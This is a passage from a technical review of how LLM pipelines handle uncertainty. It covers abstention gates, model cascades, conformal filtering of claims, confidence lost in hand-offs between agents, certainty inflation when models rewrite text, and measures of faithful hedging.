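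Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. Because so many calls to commercial models would be expensive, they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller model, FLAMe, supplied the sufficiency label. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold.

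On HotpotQA, the combination raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% in the range where accuracy was highest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy rose by over 5% when the model answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma 27B answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

The labeling method may have limited these gains. FLAMe reads at most 1,600 tokens at a time, so the system split longer contexts and labeled a context sufficient if any one piece was. If a question needs two facts and they fall in different pieces, the label will probably be wrong. The models date from 2024, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

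### One gate or several

Joren and colleagues use the sufficiency label as an input to one final decision. Many pipelines instead place a gate at each stage, rejecting a question if the search scores are low, the sampled answers disagree or the verifier rejects the answer. If each of three gates on its own would reject 10% of all questions, the pipeline answers between 70% of questions, when the gates reject entirely different ones, and 90%, when they all reject the same ones.

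Separate confidence thresholds at each stage cannot generally reproduce a single threshold on end-to-end confidence. Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each stage reports its chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded, and no stage corrects an earlier error. The end-to-end confidence is then the product of the three reported values. If each stage has a threshold of 0.85, the pipeline accepts a question that scores 0.86 at every stage, although its answer has only a 64% chance of being right. It rejects a question that scores 0.84 at one stage and 1 at the other two, although that answer has an 84% chance of being right.

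An early gate can also reject questions that the generator would have answered correctly from memory. But it avoids running later stages unnecessarily, and it can trigger a specific remedy, such as another search.

A gate can also miscalibrate a confidence if it filters on a different signal. Somani and colleagues' formula implies that a confidence calibrated on all questions stays calibrated after a gate on that same confidence, because whether an answer passes depends only on its score. In the earlier two-stage example, the generator reported a calibrated 0.80 for every answer, while the retriever gave a low probability to a quarter of the questions. If a gate removes that quarter, 91% of the remaining answers are right, but the generator still reports 0.80. The developer can refit the confidence on questions that pass the gate, or give the retrieval signal to the final calibrator and apply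 a single threshold to its output.

A conformal threshold at an early gate also depends on the stages before it. Geissler and colleagues warn that the guarantee for their passage filter does not hold in general, because whether the samples are exchangeable depends on how the retriever is set up.

### Cascades

An unsure system can also defer to a stronger model or a person. A cascade gives each question to a small, cheap model first and passes on only the doubtful cases. Chow's reasoning extends to this choice. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the small model's chance of being right, *p*<sub>2</sub> the stronger model's chance on the same question, and *k* the cost of running the stronger model.

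| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Give the small model's answer | 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> |
| Run the stronger model, then answer or abstain | *k* + the smaller of 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> and *c* |
| Abstain at once | *c* |

Suppose *c* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.05. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.6 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.85, deferring has an expected loss of 0.20, which is lower than answering (0.40) or abstaining (0.30). If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.2 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5, the stronger model would abstain too, for a total loss of 0.35, so abstaining immediately is better. If the system defers to a person instead, *k* accounts for their time and 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> is their chance of error.

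*p*<sub>2</sub> is unknown until the stronger model runs, but models tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger and colleagues use this correlation to let small models abstain early. Each model except the last has two thresholds. It answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, abstains if it is below the lower one, and defers in between. The last model can only answer or abstain, so a cascade of *k* models has 2*k* − 1 thresholds.

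They set all of these thresholds jointly to minimise

$$P(\text{wrong answer given}) + \lambda_c\, E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\, P(\text{abstention})$$

If computing is free (*λ<sub>c</sub>* = 0), this is the average cost under Chow's rule, with *λ<sub>a</sub>* in place of *c*. The method first calibrates each model's confidence with a logistic fit. It then fits a joint probability distribution to the confidences of successive models, which gives smooth formulas for the three terms. A numerical optimiser then finds the thresholds. About 300 labelled questions were enough for these fits.

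Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with cascades in which only the last model could abstain. On average across six benchmarks and a range of values for *λ<sub>c</sub>* and *λ<sub>a</sub>*, early abstention lowered the total loss by 2.2%. It cut computing costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1%. Most of the benefit came when computing was expensive and the penalty for abstaining was low.

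The averages combine very different results from individual cascades. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, early abstention cut the loss by 24% when Llama's one-billion-parameter model deferred to its 405-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, it raised the loss by 12% when Qwen2.5 32B Coder deferred to Qwen 72B. With perfectly chosen thresholds, early abstention could not raise the loss, because setting the early thresholds to zero switches it off. The increase must therefore come from errors in fitting the thresholds, which are more likely when there are more thresholds to fit. *BalanceRAG* (2026) applies joint calibration to cascades that use retrieval.

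Deferral can also make the stronger model overconfident, because it receives the difficult questions. Suppose three quarters of questions are easy, and the stronger model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If it reports 0.80 confidence on every question, it is calibrated across the full set. But if the small model defers exactly the hard questions, the stronger model will still report 0.80 and be right half the time. The developer needs to recalibrate the stronger model's confidence on deferred questions.

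### Removing claims with a guarantee

When only one detail in a long answer is doubtful, abstaining discards the rest of the answer too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to delete the doubtful details and guarantee that what remains is correct with a chosen probability.

A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring function rates each one. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold, and a model merges the rest into a new text. To set the threshold, the developer labels each claim in a set of calibration answers as right or wrong. Each calibration answer then receives the score of its most convincing false claim:

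$$V_i = \max_{j:\ \text{claim } j \text{ is false}} r_{ij}$$

Here *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of claim *j* in answer *i*. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value of *V*. The threshold is the conformal quantile of the *V* values. For a new answer, *V* falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − *α*, and when it does, every claim that scores above the threshold is correct.

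Suppose an answer about a bridge makes four claims, with scores of 0.92 for its opening year, 0.81 for its number of lanes, 0.55 for its architect and 0.30 for its cost. If the threshold is 0.7, the system keeps only the year and the number of lanes. The shorter answer works like a larger prediction set, because it is compatible with any architect and any cost. Similarly, "it opened between 1985 and 1995" is right whether the year is 1987 or 1991.

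Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets, without retrieval. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels. The best score was how often a claim reappeared in five other sampled answers. On FActScore, a set of requests for biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, with about half the claims removed. On Natural Questions, the share rose by about 15 points with a quarter of the claims removed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain was similar with only a tenth removed.

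As with prediction sets, the result depends on the calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto split the answers at random into calibration and test halves, the measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Much of that variation arose because each half contained only 25 answers. The guarantee also assumes that the merging model neither adds nor drops a claim.

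### Using the retrieved passages

Conformal-RAG, which Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) present in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, scores claims with information from the search. For a question *x*, retrieved documents *d* and a claim *c*,

$$R(c) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_d\; \cos(x,d)\,\cos(c,d)\Bigr)$$

The cosines compare embeddings, so a claim scores highly if some document resembles both the question and the claim. A language model labels the calibration claims by checking them against reference answers, which saves manual work but makes the guarantee depend on the accuracy of those labels. The method can also set a different threshold for each topic or level of difficulty, so that the guarantee holds within each group.

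Feng and colleagues report that their method keeps up to 60% more good claims than filtering without retrieval information, at the same guaranteed level. But a claim's similarity to a retrieved passage is weak evidence that the claim is true. The claims "the bridge opened in 1987" and "the bridge opened in 1991" probably have very similar embeddings, so a passage that supports one will also give the other a high score. Calibration compensates by raising the threshold, which removes more true claims.

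Filtering can remove most of the claims in a system's answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the same score to a system that searches up to three times before answering, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, 56–76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering at a 95% target raised this share to 96–97%, but it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers with no claims at all.

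An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains nothing false. If a filter empties 90% of answers and 60% of the rest are fully supported, 96% of all answers count as fully supported. The table therefore gives results for GPT-4o-mini that measure full support only among answers with at least one claim left.

| Dataset and target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
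|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

A stricter target made the surviving answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it mostly produced more empty answers and hardly improved the reliability of those that survived. The 72% is a rough estimate because only about three answers survived from the 30 questions in each test half.

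The small calibration sets probably made the losses at 95% worse. With 30 calibration answers, the conformal quantile is the largest of the 30 values, so the most convincing false claim in the set determines the threshold. A larger set would allow a threshold nearer the 95th percentile. The labels are another weakness, because the model that wrote each answer also judged whether the answer's claims were supported.

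A more recent model does better, but filtering still removes most of its text. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), the model decides when to search again, and the same kind of filter then runs on the finished answer. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a 95% target raised the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65% to 89%, but left only 17% of questions with any text. On TriviaQA, 51% of questions still had text, and 96% of those answers were fully supported.

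### When conditions change

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ruled out retrieval errors by always supplying a reference text sufficient to answer the question. The guarantee still failed when the calibration and test claims came from different models. They calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 claims and tested on answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially at strict levels and on mathematics problems.

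The same study replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as more claims were replaced. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty, because the scores could not separate the false claims from the true ones. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. An entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models as a scorer while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

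Other methods try to preserve more of the text. *CiteGuard* limits the average share of unsupported claims among those it keeps, rather than requiring every claim in an answer to be right. A twenty-claim answer with one false claim is within a 10% limit but would fail the stricter requirement. For each claim, the system calculates a p-value, which is small if an unsupported claim would rarely score so high. It sorts the *m* p-values and keeps the *i* claims with the smallest ones, where *i* is the largest number for which

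$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{m}$$

With *α* = 0.1 and p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.4, the limits are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, so the procedure keeps the first three claims. On FEVER and Natural Questions, the share of unsupported claims fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and 86–92% of the supported claims survived. This loss of supported claims is much smaller than in Rehman and Yeh's tests, but the guarantee for any single answer is weaker. Mohri and Hashimoto had also tried allowing some false claims, but they still required most answers to stay within the allowance and gained little.

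Deleting claims can also break an argument, for example when a mathematical solution loses a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples complete answers whose claims all score well, and calibrates how high the scores must be. It reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion, especially where claims depend on one another. The method works poorly when the model almost never produces an answer whose claims all score well.

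### What the reader sees

After filtering, the text doesn't show how confident the system was in each remaining claim. In the bridge example, the year scored 0.92 and the number of lanes 0.81, but the merged text states both in the same way. Displaying a target of 90% wouldn't tell the reader how reliable either claim is, because the target applies to whole answers, averaged over questions. The reader also can't tell that the original answer named an architect and a cost.

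The filter can delete a warning. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 responded to a request about John Estes with a list of four people of that name and a note that it needed more information to identify the right one. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. Each remaining claim may be true, but a user who wanted one of the others no longer learns that the name is ambiguous. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest giving users the list of separate claims with the merged text so that they can check the merge. The list could also show each claim's score.

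## How answers written in prose lose the signal

A pipeline may calculate a calibrated probability of 0.695 for "1987" and then write "It was 1987", the same sentence it would write at 0.99. This loss could have four causes. The stage that writes the answer may never receive the probability, or it may use the same sentence for many different degrees of doubt. Rewriting may turn a cautious draft into a firm one. Training and grading may also have taught the model that confident answers score higher. A developer can pass the probability to the writing stage with a few lines of code, but can't easily undo what a model learned in training.

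### The writer never receives the score

Language models in a pipeline usually pass each other text, which can omit the uncertainty behind an answer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a position paper with small experiments. One component makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the result, which looks finished. The next component then trusts the result more than the decision justifies.

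In one of their illustrations, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the stage that reads the search results passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and comes from Germany, nothing prompts the stage that writes the answer to mention a second composer.

A pipeline can act on a confidence score without showing it to the writer. Xia and colleagues distinguish a signal that decides whether a stage runs from one that the stage receives and interprets. Suppose a gate sends drafts to the writer if the verifier scores them at 0.8 or more. Drafts that scored 0.81 and 0.99 both pass, and the writer receives them without their scores.

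Measuring the writer's own uncertainty does not recover the missing score. *Lost in Communication*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this with a subagent that answered and an orchestrator that relayed the reply. It applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was fixed. The paper calls this "vanishing uncertainty".

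The result fits the earlier point about samples drawn from one set of passages. If the prompt gives the answer as 1987, ten sampled replies will probably all say 1987, whether the subagent's confidence was 0.5 or 0.99. The estimators then correctly give low uncertainty about what the orchestrator will write. Noise may also account for part of the weak correlation. If half the variance in each of two measures is independent noise, the measures will have a correlation of only 0.5 even when the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated.

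Several experiments suggest that passing the score along can help. Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested was less overconfident about upstream output when it also received an uncertainty signal. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, models with partial information solved mazes together. They made better decisions when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged chosen actions. The advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased, and correcting the bias afterwards improved decisions again. Passing the writer the 0.95 from a best-guess hand-off would therefore do little good.

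The form of the signal also affects how well models use it. *DebUnc* (2024) studied debates in which language models see one another's answers and confidence. Stating the confidence in the prompt worked less well than adjusting the model's attention directly to give more weight to text from the more confident participants. Most developers who use a commercial model can only change the prompt. These debate and maze experiments measured the quality of decisions and did not test how well a writer given a score of 0.7 would put it into words.

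### Many states of doubt, one sentence

Passing on only the chosen output also makes very different situations look the same. Shi and colleagues give the example of a component choosing among three search queries, *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>. Its probabilities for them might be either of

$$\pi_1 = (0.95,\ 0.03,\ 0.02) \qquad \pi_2 = (0.36,\ 0.34,\ 0.30)$$

The first distribution has an entropy of 0.33 bits. The second has 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. A rule Φ that selects the most likely query gives *q*<sub>1</sub> in both cases, so for any estimate *g* that a later stage computes from the query alone,

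$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) = q_1 \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

A verifier with its own source of evidence may still detect that *q*<sub>1</sub> was a poor query, but it cannot detect that *q*<sub>2</sub> was almost as likely to be chosen. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish propagating uncertainty from estimating it again after the hand-off.

In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues tested how much of the uncertainty different hand-offs preserve. Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, used a web-search tool to answer each HotpotQA question 20 times. They labelled each question as high or low in uncertainty based on the semantic entropy of its answers. A downstream predictor then tried to recover the label from what the model passed on.

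| What the predictor receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that hand-offs should include "latent uncertainty", information from the model's internal activations. The comparison with a numerical score is weaker than it looks, because the labels come from the entropy of the sampled answers. Passing on that entropy would have given an AUROC of 1, so the 0.667 reflects a poor choice of score rather than a limit on what one number can convey.

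The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Shi and colleagues separately analysed 600 questions, of which 79% were highly uncertain by a strict threshold. If the accuracy comparison used the same labels, always predicting "high" would have matched the accuracy of the verbal description. The labels record how much the model's answers varied, so even the AUROC of 0.874 does not measure how well the internal state identifies wrong answers.

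A single number omits the reason for the doubt. The writer cannot tell from a score of 0.6 whether the film had two composers or the search found nothing useful. Internal states may contain more of this information, but using them requires access to the model and a downstream component that can interpret them. Shi and colleagues accept that numbers and explanations are still useful where the risk is simple.

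A few distinctions in wording can be enough to tell the user how likely an answer is to be right. For example, the calibrated score from the discussion of abstention was 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 or 0.30, each on a fifth of questions. Its credit for telling cases apart, in the three-term split of the Brier score given earlier, is 0.055. The table shows how much of this credit the wording would preserve if the writer used each phrase consistently.

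| Wording | Share of the credit preserved |
|---|---|
| "It was 1987" for every score | 0% |
| "It was 1987" for 0.95 and 0.85, and "It was probably 1987" for the rest | 69% |
| The same, but "It was possibly 1987" for 0.30 | 91% |

Prose can keep much of the signal. It is harder to get the writer to use "probably" for the right answers and to keep the word through later edits.

### How rewriting changes certainty

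A rewrite inflates certainty if it makes the same claim as its source but with more certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and also rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. In one example, a report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual feature, and Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

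A sixth model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged which text in each pair expressed more certainty. It received each pair in both orders, with no indication of which text was the original. The table gives the share of rewrites whose certainty changed and the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science: paraphrase, news | X-ray reports: paraphrase, simplified | Increases per decrease: science, X-ray reports |
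|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5%, 44.3% | 25.8%, 12.5% | 0.9, 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1%, 74.8% | 29.1%, 20.1% | 1.5, 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2%, 75.3% | 24.3%, 26.8% | 1.7, 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1%, 57.7% | 31.1%, 18.2% | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0%, 69.3% | 38.3%, 26.0% | 1.0, 0.6 |

Gemini changed the certainty of 75% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news, the highest rate. Claude and Gemini often dropped hedges by adopting phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered". Even in plain paraphrasing, every model changed the certainty of more than a third of the findings.

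The models were most likely to change the certainty of tentative sentences. Except for gpt-5.4-nano, they raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most certain ones. Some asymmetry is inevitable within each group, since a very firm sentence can hardly become firmer. Belem and colleagues made the groups equal in size, so this limit alone would not favour increases overall. In a pipeline, rewriting is therefore most likely to change the answers whose hedges matter most.

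People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues checked the judge on 240 pairs rated by 129 annotators, who agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is at least as good as one person, but some of the changes it counts are probably noise. If that noise is equally likely in both directions, it inflates the overall rates and makes the imbalance between increases and decreases look smaller than it is.

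Larger models did not solve the problem. The next table lists increases and decreases separately for the largest model the study tested from each of three developers.

| Model | News rewriting: raised, lowered | X-ray paraphrasing: raised, lowered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1%, 31.0% | 16.2%, 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7%, 24.0% | 17.4%, 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9%, 19.6% | 15.5%, 3.1% |

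When rewriting news, gpt-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. This is an exception to the general tendency that Belem and colleagues describe, and it suggests that language models don't inevitably inflate certainty when they rewrite text. The judge belongs to the same model family as gpt-5.4, which could bias the comparison, although an older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

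Summaries of whole documents can also omit or merge claims. Belem and colleagues matched each claim in 500 academic abstracts with its counterpart in the new text. Certainty changed for 15–25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full X-ray findings, certainty changed for only 2–5% of sentences. The team treats these results as preliminary because they had validated their judge against people only for single sentences.

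Asking the model to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty helped only partly. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific text and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but errors that balance out still remove information about individual answers. If a writer drops "probably" from half the sentences that contain it and adds it to an equal number that don't, the text has no overall bias, but its wording is a much less useful signal of how certain each answer is.

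### Repeated rewriting

A pipeline may rewrite the same claim several times, for example in a draft, a summary of the draft and a final reply. In another experiment, each model paraphrased its own previous output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but in X-ray reports the share of sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share made less certain hardly changed for any model.

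The share of firmer sentences grows more slowly than it would if the errors were independent. If every paraphrase had a separate 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, 67% of sentences would be firmer after five paraphrases. Some sentences must therefore be much more likely than others to become firmer. The X-ray reports contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per word as the scientific findings (4.84 against 1.54 per 100 words), which gave the models more hedges to remove, though Belem and colleagues do not claim that this caused the difference.

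Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains and found a different pattern. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a text through 100 steps, each instructing it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The texts all moved towards moderate confidence, whether they began very tentative or very confident.

They also followed 26 details in an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, whereas hedges, quotations and supporting figures disappeared quickly. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details. The article contained only two details classed as hedges, too few to estimate a precise rate of loss for hedging.

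A model told to share the important parts can omit details, whereas Belem and colleagues asked for the same meaning in new words. This difference in instructions may explain some of the difference in certainty, as may the length of the chains. If every answer ends up sounding moderately sure, the wording may be right on average, but it no longer separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, which can be as harmful to a confidence signal as inflated confidence.

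### Wider claims and firmer claims

A summary can also overstate a finding by extending it to more people or situations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three ways of widening a claim:

- A generic statement drops the quantity or group, as when a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients.
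- A change from past to present tense turns what happened in a study into something that happens generally.
- A recommendation tells people what to do when the original only reported a result.

One hundred medical articles also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a generalised claim were 4.85 times as high for the language models as for the experts. This ratio covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the ratios for individual models ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles on this measure.

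The comparison with original abstracts covered all ten models. The odds were about 2.6 times those of the abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo, 9 times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for Llama 3.3 70B. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close. Its estimated odds ratio of 2.3 (*p* = 0.064) was almost the same as the statistically significant 2.4 for ChatGPT-4.5 (*p* = 0.047). Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.3, are better evidence that a model can avoid the problem.

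Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised claim compared with simply asking for a summary. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a claim. With the simple prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty did some good, perhaps because it named the property it was meant to protect.

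The two studies seem to disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they suggest lower temperatures as a remedy. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, mostly through more cases of increased certainty.

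Both results can be true, because the studies count different changes. Suppose the source reads "In 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain."

| Rewrite | Wider claim (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Firmer claim (Belem and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug may reduce pain." | Yes | No |
| "In 40 patients, the drug reduced pain." | No | Yes |
| "The drug reduces pain." | Yes | Yes |

At temperature 0, a model might produce more rewrites like the second and fewer like the first. The experiments also differ in other ways. Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries of whole abstracts by models from 2023 to 2025, with only 400 summaries at temperature 0. Belem and colleagues reran their single-sentence experiments on newer models, comparing greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1. Scoring the same outputs on both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.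 Until someone does that, Peters and Chin-Yee's result is weak evidence that a lower temperature preserves hedges.

Human writers also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which media coverage stated about 30% of scientific findings more strongly than the original research did. When their judge compared original findings with news reports written by people, certainty had changed in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44–75% for the models' news rewrites. This comparison is rough because the journalists had additional context and different aims. The expert summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study suggest that careful human writers can largely avoid widening claims.

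Changes in published writing are harder to attribute to language models. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) analysed 44,946 machine-learning papers and found 23% less hedging in those submitted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Jang, Lee and Choi suggest that writing with AI assistance made the prose more confident. But the later group includes conferences that the earlier group lacks, and its papers are 48% longer. *SciZoom* also cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If only that share of the papers had changed, those papers would have had to lose nearly all their hedges to produce a 23% fall. Either AI use was much more common in the papers *SciZoom* analysed or something else contributed.

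### What training and grading reward

A benchmark that awards one point for a right answer and zero for anything else gives a model no reason to abstain. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from admitting that it does not know. In Chow's rule, this is equivalent to making the penalty for abstaining equal to the penalty for an error (*c* = 1), so the system should always answer.

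A benchmark that scores only accuracy treats hedged answers differently from abstentions. A grader that checks for "1987" will usually accept "It was probably 1987" as readily as "It was 1987". The scoring therefore doesn't penalize the word "probably", but it also doesn't reward the model for matching its wording to its confidence. The answer "1987 or 1991" is more likely to be marked wrong, even when it describes the evidence best.

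Experiments with DualStake provide some evidence that these incentives affect stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B was poorly calibrated when trained only for accuracy, and adding a Brier-based reward cut its calibration error by more than half. But DualStake's own reward favours extreme values, so training can encourage overstatement even when it takes confidence into account.

Preference training can penalise hedging directly. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which compared models before and after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A preference for words that strengthen certainty appeared after the reinforcement learning. The study also found that reward models and the human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty.

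A small preference among raters can have a large effect on what a generator writes. Suppose an unhedged sentence scores 0.5 points higher than the hedged version of the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the unhedged version only 62% of the time, but a generator trained to maximise the score would always do better by writing it. Raters who check facts would weaken this incentive. Suppose the unhedged version lost 2 points when a rater noticed that it was wrong and gained 0.5 points otherwise. For an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, unhedged wording would still raise the expected score unless raters caught at least two thirds of the errors.

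It is less clear whether training causes the inflation found in rewriting. Belem and colleagues note that the earlier studies tested question answering, where the model expresses its own confidence, rather than rewriting, where it should preserve someone else's. They tested one alternative explanation, that models strengthen claims they already believe, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's beliefs and the changes it made. Another possible explanation, that models imitate the style of the genre, fits the journalistic phrases in the news rewrites but not the inflation in plain paraphrases.

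The exceptions also count against a simple explanation based on training. Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray reports, and gpt-5.4 did the same on news, although both models had been through post-training. If post-training is responsible, its effect must depend on the developer's method and on the task. A more direct test would be to give a model the same rewriting tasks before and after each phase of its training.

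OpenAI acknowledged the wider problem in February 2025, when it launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report with citations. The announcement listed weak confidence calibration among the limitations and said that the system often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Such an admission doesn't identify the cause, which a developer can start to find by recording the score that reaches the writer, the certainty of the draft and the certainty of the final text for the same set of questions. If the score never arrives, the problem is in the hand-off. If it arrives but the draft doesn't reflect it, the developer has to change the prompt or the model. If the draft expresses doubt and the final text doesn't, the last rewrite removed it.

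## Methods that make the written answer state its confidence

A developer who wants "It was probably 1987" instead of "It was 1987" can prompt the writing model to hedge, train it to state its confidence, or have a program choose the words. Comparing these three methods requires a measure of how well an answer's wording matches a given confidence level.

### Faithful uncertainty

The usual measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For an answer with *n* claims *A<sub>i</sub>*, they define

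$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

The decisiveness of a claim, dec, is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after reading only the answer. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and the claim's confidence, conf, is the share of those answers that do not contradict it. A language model judge scores decisiveness and checks for contradictions.

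Suppose an answer gives a bridge's opening year and its number of lanes. Eight of the 20 new answers contradict the year and two contradict the number of lanes, so the confidence is 0.6 for the year and 0.9 for the lanes. If a flat statement has a decisiveness of 1 and "probably" lowers it to 0.7, the score depends on which of the two claims "probably" is attached to.

| Answer | Gap for the year | Gap for the lanes | Faithfulness |
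|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1987. It probably has four lanes." | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1987. It has four lanes." | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 |

The score does not depend on whether the claims are true. If a model gives the same wrong year 20 times, stating that year without hedging is perfectly faithful.

A plain average over many answers would favour confident models, because the score of a model that never hedges equals its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on the resulting metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

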